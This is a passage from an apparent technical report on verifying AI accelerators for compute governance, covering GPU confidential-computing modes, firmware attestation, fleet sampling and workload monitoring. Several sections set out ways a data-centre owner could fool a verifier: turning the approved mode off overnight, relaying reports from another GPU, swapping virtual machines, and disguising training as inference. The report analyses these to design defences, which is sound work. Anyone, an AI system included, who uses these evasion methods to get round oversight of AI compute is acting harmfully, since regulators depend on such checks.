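Owners who run their servers with Kubernetes, a common system for managing large groups of machines, can use an even simpler method. According to NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*, the administrator changes one label on a server, and NVIDIA's software then changes the mode and resets the GPUs.

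Tenants usually can't change the confidential computing (CC) mode themselves. Moon (2025), in *How can I change the CC mode of H100 NVL*, reported that trying to turn it off from inside a rented Azure virtual machine failed with "Operation not permitted". NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* gives an example in which the cloud company configures the mode and the tenant doesn't have to think about it. This works well if the verifier is worried about the tenant, but the owner can still change the mode.

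Under the rule, the owner of a certified GPU should not be able to turn off approved mode without the verifier finding out. Current GPUs don't enforce this, so it is a requirement for future products. For now, the verifier has to rely on frequent checks.

| Function | What it can alter or reveal | State in confidential-computing mode | Verdict | Cost of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware debug port | Code, memory and keys | Off | Disable | Harder to diagnose broken GPUs |
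| Firmware update | Almost all code on the device | Signed images only | Restrict to reviewed images | No security fixes |
| Firmware rollback | Brings back old flaws | NVIDIA aims to resist it | Disable below a minimum version | No retreat from a bad release |
| BMC | Firmware, BIOS, power and GPU mode | Sees only the GPU's health, but still controls the server | Leave readings and power control on; restrict changes | Technicians have to visit each server |
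| Host access to registers | GPU settings and memory | Mostly blocked | Disable except for a documented list | Fewer diagnostic tools |
| Developer mode | Exposes protected information | Separate mode that fails attestation | Disable | Separate servers for profiling |
| Performance counters | Reveal the workload's behaviour | Off | Disable | Harder to find slow code |
| Partitioning | How users share a GPU | MIG unsupported | Disable | Small jobs need whole GPUs |
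| Links between GPUs | Other GPUs' memory | Varies by generation | Restrict to attested GPUs | Large models become impractical |
| Power and clock limits | Speed and energy use | No restriction in NVIDIA's lists of limitations | Leave on within the tested range | Risk of overloading the power supply |
| Error reporting | Resetting counts hides past faults | Health readings stay on | Leave on; lock ECC on | Faults go unnoticed |
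| Mode switch | Every protection the mode provides | Owner can still use it | Disable once the mode is on | GPUs can't alternate between confidential and ordinary jobs |

### Four ways to lock a setting

Fuses are the strongest way to lock a setting, because they are tiny links in the chip that the manufacturer can burn once and never restore. NVIDIA already uses them to store each H100's identity key. They are well suited to disabling a debug port that should never work again outside the factory. They can also enforce a minimum firmware version, with the device burning another fuse each time the minimum goes up. They are a poor choice for any setting an owner might have good reason to reverse.

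A signed configuration is more flexible. The device accepts a settings file only if it is signed with the right key, and who holds that key matters more than the cryptography. If only the owner holds it, the signature prevents outsiders from changing the settings but not the owner. A verifier who doubts the owner should insist that every change also be signed with a key the verifier holds.

Some settings take effect only after a reset, so nobody can use them to change the device during a job. A check made since the last reset also remains valid for those settings. The owner can still reset the device to apply new ones.

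Erasure on change makes the owner lose something, as when a Luna HSM destroys its keys.

Switching the H100 to a new mode requires a reset, during which the GPU blocks access to its memory until the firmware has wiped it. The reset also erases the session keys, but the GPU keeps its permanent identity key. This limited erasure protects a departing customer's data very well, but an owner who wants to cheat loses almost nothing by switching modes.

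Suppose the verifier checks all 4,000 GPUs at 6 p.m. and plans to return at 8 a.m. The owner turns the mode off at 6:05 p.m., and NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the change might take a minute or two to show up in Kubernetes. The GPUs can then run anything the owner chooses overnight. Just before 8 a.m., the owner turns the mode back on, reloads the original model from disk and passes the second check. A Luna's owner would find it harder to hide such a switch. NVIDIA's instructions for changing the mode don't mention a permanent count of changes that would reveal what the owner had done.

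NVIDIA could make the switch much stronger in two ways. The GPU could keep a counter that rises with every mode change and never goes down, and include the count in attestation reports. The verifier would see at 8 a.m. that the count had risen by two. Alternatively, the verifier could store a secret key in each GPU during an inspection, and the GPU could destroy the key whenever someone turned the mode off. The owner would then need another inspection before the GPU counted as verified. This would work much like the Luna's erasure, because the owner couldn't restore the key from a backup.

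I think the counter is the better first step because it needs no new keys and lets an honest owner change modes without calling an inspector. The erasable key is worth the extra trouble when even one night in an unapproved mode would be serious.

### A configuration profile for one server

The certifier has to record the chosen settings in a form that someone can check. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a useful model. It divides a server into layers, from the hardware to the network, and lists the required configuration for each layer and who supplies the evidence. NVIDIA's completed example, for a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, requires, among other things, confidential-computing mode on every GPU and no remote login to the virtual machine.

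NVIDIA wrote the template for customers who want to run models privately, and a verifier would need to tighten it. The driver version in NVIDIA's example is "580+", which accepts every later driver, reviewed or not. Much of the evidence comes from commands that the operator runs on its own machine. The example tests only things that should work, such as attestation succeeding, and a verifier also needs to test things that should fail.

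The sample below adapts the template to an H100 server with AMD processors. The versions listed are examples, and a real profile would use versions that had passed review.

| Layer | Required configuration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Named model and serial number; exact BIOS and BMC versions | Inspection and signed measurements |
| CPU protection | AMD SEV-SNP on; exact firmware version | CPU attestation |
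| GPUs and switches | Eight H100s and four switches in Protected PCIe mode; HGX firmware 1.9.0; VBIOS 96.00.DA.00.0C | GPU and switch attestation |
| Driver | Version 580.126.16; hash of its GSP firmware | Attestation and the reviewer's signed report |
| Virtual machine | One approved image hash; no remote login or administrator shell | CPU attestation and image review |
| Management functions | Debug port, developer mode and counters off; ECC on; older firmware blocked; BMC limited to readings and power control | Attestation where it covers the setting; otherwise a test by the inspector |
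| Network | BMC on a separate network; connections only to listed addresses | Inspector's scan |
| FIPS certificate | Number 5446; tested firmware version recorded beside the installed one | NIST's security policy |
| Tests that should fail | Attestation in developer mode; installing an older VBIOS; changing the BIOS with only the owner's password | Inspector |

The certificate row shows any mismatch between the tested and installed firmware. If they differ, the profile can still be useful, provided another reviewer has examined the installed version.

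The management row has the weakest evidence, because some of its settings may not appear in any signed report. An inspector can test the BMC's limits on one server in an afternoon, but not on 500 servers every day. The verifier could test a random sample of servers and accept weaker, older evidence for this row than for the GPUs.

Profiles also have to change when owners deploy the hardware differently. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, reports that NVIDIA announced "Confidential Bare Metal" for Grace Blackwell systems on 21 October 2026. Tenants would have to build and harden the host operating system themselves. A profile for such a system would need a detailed section on the host, which is outside the protected virtual machine in the sample above.

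### Can operators run a fleet this way?

Operators cannot run thousands of servers without remote monitoring and repair, and NVIDIA agrees. Nertney and Mandakolathur call remote management paramount in data centres that can have millions of servers. Cisco's guide to one of its current GPU servers covers remote health checks, logs, alerts, screen and keyboard control, start-up control and firmware upgrades. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page also lists the May 2026 launch of Fleet Intelligence, a product for monitoring large numbers of GPUs in real time.

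Most of this work is compatible with the rule. Health checks, alerts and inventories only read information that the mode already allows. A technician can restart a server remotely, and if it starts in the approved configuration, it passes attestation and returns to service. Signed firmware updates can still arrive over the network. Remote control of the screen and keyboard, changes to BIOS settings and detailed debugging conflict with the rule because the person doing the repair could also change what the server runs.

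For those repairs, the operator can take the server out of the verified group:

1. The operator tells the verifier which server is leaving and why.
2. The server finishes or abandons its work, and the operator wipes its GPUs.
3. Technicians turn on whatever functions they need and repair it.
4. The operator restores the approved profile.
5. The server passes attestation and any tests for settings that attestation doesn't cover, and then rejoins the group.

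The operator would still lose time to this. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, if someone clears the ready bit after attestation, the driver won't load until they reset the whole virtual machine. A GPU that is slow only under a customer's real workload would be especially frustrating, because the tools for finding the cause are off and moving the workload elsewhere might make the problem disappear. Operators would probably replace some GPUs that they would otherwise have fixed.

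An owner could also abuse the repair process by declaring hundreds of healthy GPUs broken and using them in secret. The verifier should limit how many servers can be under repair at once and for how long. With a 2% limit, for example, ten of the 500 servers could be under repair, leaving up to 80 GPUs unverified. If ten isn't enough, the operator should have to show an inspector the broken machines before taking out any more.

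## Checking the firmware and settings of deployed accelerators

A configuration profile records what each server should run. The verifier can't look inside a chip to check that it matches the profile, so most of the evidence for Claim 4 (the reviewed firmware and settings are in force on this device now) comes from a report that the GPU itself signs. That report depends on the start-up sequence, which is also the main evidence for Claim 2 (the device runs only reviewed images).

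### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

On a Hopper GPU, start-up passes through as many as four controllers. Gu and colleagues pieced together the details:

1. The external root of trust, if the server has one, is a Microchip controller called the CEC1736. It checks the firmware of the FSP, the GPU's security processor.
2. The FSP's own boot ROM checks the same firmware, so an attacker would have to defeat two separate checks to alter it.
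3. The GSP, the management processor, starts next, using firmware that the driver has placed in ordinary server memory. The FSP checks the first piece, which checks the rest.
4. SEC2, another security processor, creates the protected region of GPU memory. It probably also switches on confidential-computing mode and produces attestation reports.

We say "probably" because NVIDIA's material conflicts. A company talk assigned the last two jobs to the FSP, while its patents assign them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is reasonable for a customer, but a certifier needs to know which processor does these jobs, because a certificate for the FSP alone might leave out the processor that signs the reports. The startup order may also differ between generations, since the driver's code suggests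 that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell.

The driver delivers GSP firmware at every start, so a driver update may replace a reviewed image with a different NVIDIA-signed one. Secure boot would accept both, so Claim 2 also requires a list of reviewed images and a way to find out which image the GPU loaded.

### The attestation procedure

NVIDIA runs three online services for this purpose, which NVIDIA defines in its September 2026 licence terms. One publishes reference values for firmware and drivers. Another reports whether a certificate is still valid. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), compares a device's evidence with the reference values and returns a signed pass or fail. A verifier can use NRAS or make the comparison on its own computer, in seven steps:

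1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number. The report has to include it, so the owner can't reuse last week's report.
2. **Certificates.** The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, linking the key that signs the report to NVIDIA. It replaces the last one, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.
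3. **Revocation.** The verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of these certificates.
4. **Report.** The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier checks the signature and the random number.
5. **Reference values.** The verifier downloads two signed files from NVIDIA, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version, and checks their signatures and certificates too.
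6. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with the values that the two files allow.
7. **Verdict.** The GPU passes only if every check succeeds.

The GPU derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its early firmware. Changing that firmware changes the key, so altered firmware is hard to pass off as the original unless someone has extracted the secret.

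NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields that the current format can include for each GPU, such as a device identifier, whether secure boot is on and whether debug facilities are enabled. The verifier therefore doesn't need an inspector to check the debug setting. The list has no field for the power limit, the error-correction mode or the number of times the GPU's mode has been changed. The 64 records may cover some other settings, but the verifier can't tell which ones from a matching hash.

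The current format also reports the comparison only as "success" or "fail". An older format could list the records that didn't match, which is much more useful to someone investigating a failure. A verifier who expects disputes should keep the full report and be able to repeat the comparison.

### One pass and three failures

Suppose the verifier checks an H100 with VBIOS 96.00.DA.00.0C and driver 580.126.16, and NVIDIA has published reference values for both. The report contains the right random number, the certificates are valid, the measurements match the reference values, and the device identifier is on the verifier's list for that server. The GPU passes, and the verifier records the time.

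Suppose the owner installs a VBIOS version for which NVIDIA has published no reference values. The GPU's signature is still valid, but the lookup at step 5 fails. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that confidential computing may not support that version, and advises against using versions that keep failing. The failed lookup isn't evidence of tampering, but the verifier has nothing to compare the GPU's measurements against. The GPU should therefore stay off the verified list until the owner installs a version that has reference values.

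A GPU can fail the check even when its report is accurate and every hash matches the reference file. This happens when NVIDIA has revoked the certificate used to sign that file, perhaps because the firmware has a serious flaw, and no longer vouches for the firmware.

NVIDIA also has a milder status, "certificate hold", which it uses for pre-release drivers. NVIDIA's *Releases* records that NRAS passed these drivers until December 2024. NRAS now fails them unless the requester opts in to accepting them. A verifier should therefore make the request itself or find out which options the owner used.

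Withdrawals work only if the verifier learns of them. NVIDIA offers software that lets customers keep local copies of reference values and certificate statuses. It requires customers who provide such copies to their own users to publish how often they refresh them and to pass on revocations promptly. But an owner who wants to keep using flawed firmware has a reason to refresh slowly, so the verifier should get this information directly from NVIDIA.

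An owner could hide an altered GPU by submitting a genuine report from an unaltered H100 kept elsewhere. When the verifier challenges the altered GPU, the owner's software forwards the challenge to the H100 and returns its report. The report is fresh, its signature is valid and its measurements match, so NRAS would pass it. Only the device identifier is wrong, and the verifier will notice only if it already knows which GPU belongs in that server.

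A correct identifier shows which GPU produced the report but not where that GPU is. The owner could move the listed GPU to another room and put an unlisted one in its place. An inspector can make this harder by disconnecting the server from every network and collecting the report on the spot. In a conference talk on NVIDIA's attestation plans, company engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) included relay and substitution attacks among the challenges that the industry still has to solve together.

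A verifier can also mishandle a plain mismatch by following advice written for customers. NVIDIA tells users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, and to tell the machine's owner if the problem remains. This is sensible if the likely cause is a glitch. But if the verifier suspects the owner, a reset could give the owner a chance to put the approved firmware back, so the verifier should save the failed report and inspect the server before any reset.

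### Combining attestation with the FIPS certificate

Passing attestation does not show that a GPU is running FIPS-validated firmware. Attestation compares the GPU with the versions that NVIDIA supports, while a FIPS certificate covers only the versions that a laboratory tested. A GPU that has just received a security patch may therefore pass attestation with firmware that isn't on the certificate. An H100 running the validated firmware could still fail attestation because NVIDIA has withdrawn the reference values for that firmware or the GPU is in developer mode.

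The verifier can connect the two tests because NVIDIA's reference values are public. A page by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, shows how to list the available files. Their names include version numbers. For example, one VBIOS entry ends in "96005E0001", which corresponds to version 96.00.5E.00.01. The verifier would then:

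1. Read the validated firmware versions and required settings in the security policy for the H100's certificate.
2. Download NVIDIA's reference files for those versions.
3. Ask the laboratory or NVIDIA to confirm that the hashes in the files belong to the images that the laboratory tested, since a version number alone can't prove this.
4. Mark those hashes "FIPS-validated" in its own list, and mark any others that an outside reviewer has examined "reviewed".
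5. Record two results at each check: whether the GPU passed attestation, and which mark its firmware has.

The two marks let the verifier choose openly between newer reviewed firmware and older validated firmware. The method fails if the certificate covers only a security block inside the chip, because the version number in the policy might then match none of NVIDIA's files.

The IETF page also shows entries for a network card and a GPU switch, so the verifier can use similar lists for some of the devices connected to the GPU.

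### Between one report and the next

An attestation report describes the GPU at one moment. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up. This suits a customer who wants to check a GPU before sending it the key to a confidential model, but a verifier who wants to know what the GPU does all month has to keep requesting new reports. Even repeated reports can miss an attack on running firmware, because the hashes recorded at start-up may not change if someone exploits a flaw in the GSP firmware after it loads.

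An accelerator's mode is easier to change than its firmware. A GPU can pass a check while in confidential-computing mode even though its stored setting will turn that mode off at the next reset.

Challenging GPUs at unpredictable times makes it much easier to catch an owner who turns the approved mode off every night and restores it before the inspector returns. Suppose the mode is off for about 14 hours a night. If the verifier challenges each GPU once a day at a random time, each challenge has a 58% chance of arriving while the mode is off, and the chance of catching a given GPU at least once in four days is 97%.

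Those figures assume that the owner can't switch the mode back on before answering. Changing the mode requires a reset, so the verifier should set a deadline shorter than the time a reset takes and treat a late answer as a failure until the owner explains it. Some compliant GPUs will miss the deadline because they have crashed or are under repair, so the owner needs a quick way to report these cases.

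### GPUs in ordinary mode

NVIDIA's tools now support attestation outside confidential-computing mode, but not on every GPU. The company's current software kit (NVIDIA) can collect evidence from "a supported NVIDIA GPU" in ordinary mode, but its documentation doesn't list which models qualify. According to *DEB Installation*, a guide for NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software, that software can attest Blackwell and newer GPUs in ordinary mode but monitors Hopper GPUs without attestation.

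If the 4,000 GPUs in the hall are H100s, the verifier should assume that it can get signed reports only in confidential-computing mode or Protected PCIe mode. In ordinary mode, the verifier may have to rely on version numbers that the owner's software prints, which the owner could falsify.

Leaving confidential-computing mode on slows some workloads only slightly. When NVIDIA ran a large Qwen language model on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the mode reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. The slowdown could be much larger for workloads that constantly move data between the CPU and the GPU. In the H100's early-access release, NVIDIA measured encrypted transfers at only about 4 gigabytes a second.

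### Servers with several GPUs

Some of NVIDIA's older documentation is now misleading. For example, *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes giving several GPUs to one confidential container as unsupported, but NVIDIA's main eight-GPU servers supported this by late 2026.

NVIDIA introduced multi-GPU attestation in stages. NRAS opened in July 2023 for the H100. It added early support for groups of GPUs and their switches in August 2024, stabilised it that October, and added Blackwell in January 2025. In August 2025, each confidential virtual machine on Blackwell could still use only one GPU. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with the 590 driver. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists both the B200 and B300 servers for multi-GPU use.

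| System | Attestation in ordinary mode | Protected configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (HGX H100 and H200) | Not in NVIDIA's fleet service | One GPU, or eight GPUs and four switches in Protected PCIe mode |
| Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | Available in the fleet service | One GPU, or up to eight with encrypted links |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Available in the fleet service | A whole rack |

A verifier can use Intel's verification service instead of NVIDIA's. Intel's service checks a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs together, and it supports groups of H100s (Intel, 2026).

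For a group of devices, NRAS returns an overall verdict and a separate result for each GPU or switch. These cover only the devices in the evidence it receives. If an owner submits reports for seven GPUs from an eight-GPU server, NRAS returns no result for the eighth, so the verifier has to count the results. A Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode should produce 12. The current report format also has an optional field that identifies the physical connections between a GPU and its switches, which could help show that the devices belong to one server.

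Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, which reduces the number of separate results. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, meaning an area of hardware that shields code and data from the rest of the system. A fleet of 4,000 GPUs would still fill 56 racks, and a training run that used all of them would also depend on the network between racks, which the verifier would have to check separately.

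### Fleet attestation services

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest existing product to what the verifier needs. The owner installs a small program on each server to collect signed evidence from the GPUs and send it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NVIDIA runs these integrity checks daily or on demand and shows the results on a dashboard. According to its release notes, Fleet Intelligence also checks servers against NVIDIA's database of known vulnerabilities, and users can request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA.

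The service was designed to help owners manage their own hardware, and installing it is optional. An owner could leave it off 50 servers, and NVIDIA's signature on the inventory report would not reveal the omission. An inventory can also contain mistakes when the owner is hiding nothing. NVIDIA has fixed a bug that gave some GB200 GPUs duplicate serial numbers. It has also fixed a bug that stopped the program from sending an initial inventory for a server if the management software couldn't detect one of the GPUs. The program now reports the GPUs it can detect. The verifier therefore still needs purchase records and a physical count.

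The data also varies in reliability. The GPU signs its firmware measurements, so the owner can't alter them on the way to NVIDIA without being detected. NVIDIA doesn't describe a similar signature for power or utilisation readings, which pass through a program on the owner's server. A verifier should therefore give a utilisation graph less weight than an attestation result, even when both appear on the same dashboard.

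Confidential computing doesn't always exclude the people a regulator wants to inspect. Late-2026 documentation from NVIDIA describes an arrangement for AI laboratories on dedicated servers that keeps out the data centre's owner but still trusts the laboratory's own administrators and host software. This arrangement is much less useful to a regulator inspecting the laboratory than to the laboratory itself.

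AMD's server processors produce signed reports for confidential virtual machines, and AMD provides the certificates needed to check the reports. Its SEV-TIO technology is designed to let those virtual machines check attached devices before trusting them. AMD has published much less about how an outsider would check the firmware on its Instinct GPUs. Before relying on these GPUs, a verifier should ask AMD for the report format, the reference values and a way to learn of withdrawals.

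Google operates its TPUs itself, so most of the checking happens inside the company. Its Titan security chips check the firmware that its servers load at start-up. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs and uses attestation so that a user's device can verify it is connecting to the protected system. But Google designs the chips, writes the firmware and runs the data centres, so an inspector would want at least the reference values to come from someone else.

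### How many devices to inspect

The verifier should request a signed report from every GPU, since software can do this automatically. It should use sampling for checks that need a person, such as confirming that a GPU is in the right server or testing what its BMC will accept.

Suppose that a fraction p of the devices in a large fleet has been altered. The chance that one randomly chosen device is unaltered is 1 − p, and the chance that n devices are all unaltered is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, that figure has to be 5% or less:

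n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The required sample, n, is 299 devices if 1% of the fleet is altered and 2,995 if 0.1% is. It is almost the same for a fleet of 100,000 as for a fleet of a million, but smaller for a fleet of 4,000, because the sample is then a noticeable share of the fleet.

| Share altered | Sample from a very large fleet | Sample from 4,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 288 (40 altered) |
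| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,108 (4 altered) |

The inspector would have to check 3,800 of the 4,000 GPUs to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered one. Sampling is therefore poor at catching an owner who needs to alter only a few devices, though it works well against one who alters many.

All these figures depend on three assumptions, and an owner can attack each of them.

Inspectors should choose individual GPUs at random rather than check all eight in each server they open. If the owner has put the 40 altered GPUs in five of the 500 servers, checking 36 whole servers covers 288 GPUs but has only a 31% chance of including an altered one. Inspectors would need to open 225 servers to reach 95%. Choosing GPUs individually avoids this problem, although it means opening many more than 36 servers. The verifier should make the choice after the owner can no longer move or reset anything.

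A random sample from the inventory can include only listed GPUs, so the check depends on the inventory being complete. If the owner keeps 100 unlisted GPUs in another building, the inspector could check all 4,000 in the hall and still miss them.

The sample size calculation assumes that the readings are truthful. If an inspection detects only half of the altered devices it examines, the sample needed to detect a 1% alteration rate rises from 299 devices to 598. If altered firmware can always produce an approved report, no sample is large enough. For the VBIOS, an inspector can avoid relying on the device's report by reading the card's memory chip with separate equipment, much as gambling inspectors do with slot machines. The GSP firmware is harder to check this way because the driver supplies it each time the GPU starts. The inspector can hash the copy on the server's disk, but that doesn't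 prove that the GPU loaded that copy.

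## Whether certified firmware limits the programs an accelerator runs

Even if every check so far succeeds and all 4,000 GPUs run reviewed firmware in the approved configuration, that does not establish claim 5, that someone has also vetted the workloads. On an HSM with no customer programs, the first four claims nearly establish the fifth, because the firmware determines what the device does. But an accelerator's firmware exists to run other programs, and a laboratory that finds it does this correctly has also shown that the GPU will run a prohibited program correctly.

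### One GPU and two jobs

For example, an H100 in the hall might run VBIOS 96.00.DA.00.0C and driver 580.126.16 in confidential-computing mode. On Monday the owner uses it for inference (running a trained model) to answer customers' questions, which the owner's agreement with the verifier permits. On Tuesday the owner uses the same GPU to train the model further, which the agreement prohibits. The verifier requests an attestation report on both days.

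The two reports contain identical firmware measurements because the owner hasn't changed the firmware, driver or settings. The training program reached the GPU later, through the driver, as the inference program had.

Training and inference also share much of their code. Inference runs forward passes, which turn an input into an output, mostly by multiplying matrices. Training adds a backward pass, also mostly matrix multiplication, which works out how each of the model's weights should change, and an optimiser update, which changes them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Confidential-computing mode makes such differences harder for outsiders to see.

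### Measuring the virtual machine or container

The verifier can extend the proof to the virtual machine that sends work to the GPU. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the CPU hashes the software loaded into it and signs the result. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that without this evidence, an attacker could change the code before loading it or run a different program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on a server with Intel processors and Blackwell GPUs, the verifier checks the CPU's report together with the GPU's, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

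Approving a software image by its hash works well for a company that serves a finished model. The verifier could approve an image that contains one inference program, no compiler and no remote login. The program would load only models whose hashes were on a list. But a research image needs Python and a framework such as PyTorch, and the training script arrives later as an ordinary file, so the image's hash is the same whichever script the researcher runs.

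Containers, which are packaged programs that share a virtual machine, could give the verifier more detail. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing many confidential machines, enforces a policy on containers and includes the GPU's evidence in each machine's combined report. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) leaves the containers' identities out of the hardware measurement so that operators can change containers freely. The verifier then has to trust a software agent to identify them, and the design does not support GPUs yet.

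The extra checks take little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that also attesting the application added about 1.27% to the time on a virtual machine with an H200, for a total of about 1.18 seconds.

A bigger problem is that the owner can stop the approved virtual machine and start another. In *Part II* of a series on hardware for AI governance, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that trusted environments like these make records harder to falsify but don't prevent a developer from using different software. The GPU's report will look the same before and after the owner swaps virtual machines. To detect this, the verifier would have to request the CPU's and GPU's reports together, at unpredictable times, for every GPU.

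### Accepting only signed programs

A game console runs only games that its manufacturer has signed, and a GPU could apply the same rule to kernels, the individual programs that run on its compute cores. Current GPUs do not apply this rule. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, write in *WarpGuard* (2026) that the software that launches kernels never verifies that a kernel is the intended one.

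The closest working example uses a much smaller device. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, put a gate in front of a matrix-multiplication accelerator on a Zynq-7020, a chip with reconfigurable logic. The processor normally starts each job by writing 12 values to the accelerator's registers, including the addresses of the data and the sizes of the matrices. With the gate in place, a job goes through four steps:

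1. A separate authority encrypts and authenticates the whole list of 12 writes, along with a sequence number.
2. The processor passes the sealed job to the gate, which holds it until it has verified every part.
3. The gate rejects the job unless its sequence number is higher than that of any job it has accepted.
4. The gate marks the approval as used and writes the registers itself.

In a test with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about 10 microseconds per job, or about 2 milliseconds for one pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs. That delay may be tolerable on a small chip, but some kernels on a data-centre GPU finish in less than 10 microseconds, so the check could take longer than the kernel itself.

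El-Hadedy also modelled a simpler rule that checked each register write separately, and it allowed jobs that combined register writes from two approved jobs. A GPU that checked kernels one at a time would have a similar weakness. An owner could try to build a training run from kernels that the verifier had approved for inference, since those kernels multiply, add and scale matrices, which covers most of what training needs.

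The gate approves data addresses but not the data stored there, which software can still change. An approved multiplication would therefore work just as well on a prohibited model's weights.

### Tracing the path a program takes

A signature shows that a program was unaltered before it started, but an attacker can exploit a flaw to change what the program does while it runs. WarpGuard uses control-flow attestation, which records the path a program takes through its code and sends the record to a verifier.

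Before the run, WarpGuard's tools map the permitted paths through the CPU program and each GPU kernel. They also list which kernels each point in the CPU program may launch, and with what settings. During the run, WarpGuard records the launches and the paths taken. GPU threads run in groups of 32, so WarpGuard normally makes one entry per group to keep the record manageable.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested the verifier with a known attack, in which an oversized value overwrites part of a kernel's memory and makes the kernel run a function it should never call. The verifier detected this immediately. Hashing the kernel would not have revealed the attack, because the kernel's code had not changed.

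Detailed tracing slowed eight image-processing models on a small Jetson Orin Nano board by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Recording only the functions that each kernel entered reduced the slowdown to a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. If the lower range applied to the hall, 4,000 GPUs would do the work of about 580 to 2,100 untraced ones. Most of the slowdown comes from the tools that insert the tracing code, so building tracing circuits into future GPUs could reduce it considerably.

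WarpGuard's security also depends on the operating system, the driver and NVIDIA's launch software, all of which a data centre's owner controls. The prototype identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that doesn't resist deliberate collisions. A person also has to compare the launches with the permitted list. These limits are reasonable for a prototype meant to protect robots from malicious sensor data. But a prohibited training program that follows its own map would pass, so someone still has to decide which programs to allow.

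### A separate processor that watches the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne propose letting the accelerator run any program while a simpler "guarantee processor" checks what it does. They call this system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A secure enclosure protects both processors from tampering. In the strongest design, all data and instructions enter and leave the accelerator through an interlock, so the verifier needs to know much less about how the accelerator works inside. A modified network card could serve as the interlock for traffic between servers.

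The guarantee processor has to determine what the accelerator computed. In the most ambitious method, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of memory. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares its results with the accelerator's. It then checks the declared operations against a rule, such as a limit on how much computation goes into one model.

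For this sampling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU. They estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second. For the hall, that comes to 40 megabytes a second, or about 3.5 terabytes a day.

Nobody can buy a flexHEG yet. Petrie and Aarne estimate that development would cost $10 million to $100 million, and think deployment could take two to four years if the parts fit existing hardware easily. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through the flexHEG's guarantee processor. A slow guarantee processor could delay thousands of GPUs, because they wait for one another's results.

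### Measurements that need no trusted firmware

A verifier who trusts neither the server nor the GPU can time the GPU's answers. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tested four ways of doing this in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). The most practical one fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. The verifier then sends a fresh random number at an unpredictable moment, and the GPU has to hash it together with the stored data. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection, and the answer arrives late.

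With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the delay exceeded 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory, and the late answer revealed it. The test uses hardly any power and barely slows other work, but on an 80-gigabyte H100 it takes up three-quarters of the memory. The other three tests keep the GPU busy with calculations, which uses more power and slows legitimate jobs.

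Monfared and colleagues do not give false-positive or false-negative rates, so a verifier can't yet set a reliable pass mark. The memory test also can't distinguish training from a large inference job. It is better suited to checking that a GPU is nearly idle, which an owner might claim about machines held in reserve.

Power measurements can distinguish training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply cable of one H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in power during the optimiser update.

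They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained with examples of the other three but not of that one. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings. The fourth mixes inference with occasional LoRA updates, which change only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught this disguise 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule for checking for the dip raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

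These results come from a single GPU. Covering the hall would take 4,000 probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need to monitor them continuously on site.

### Who would keep the list?

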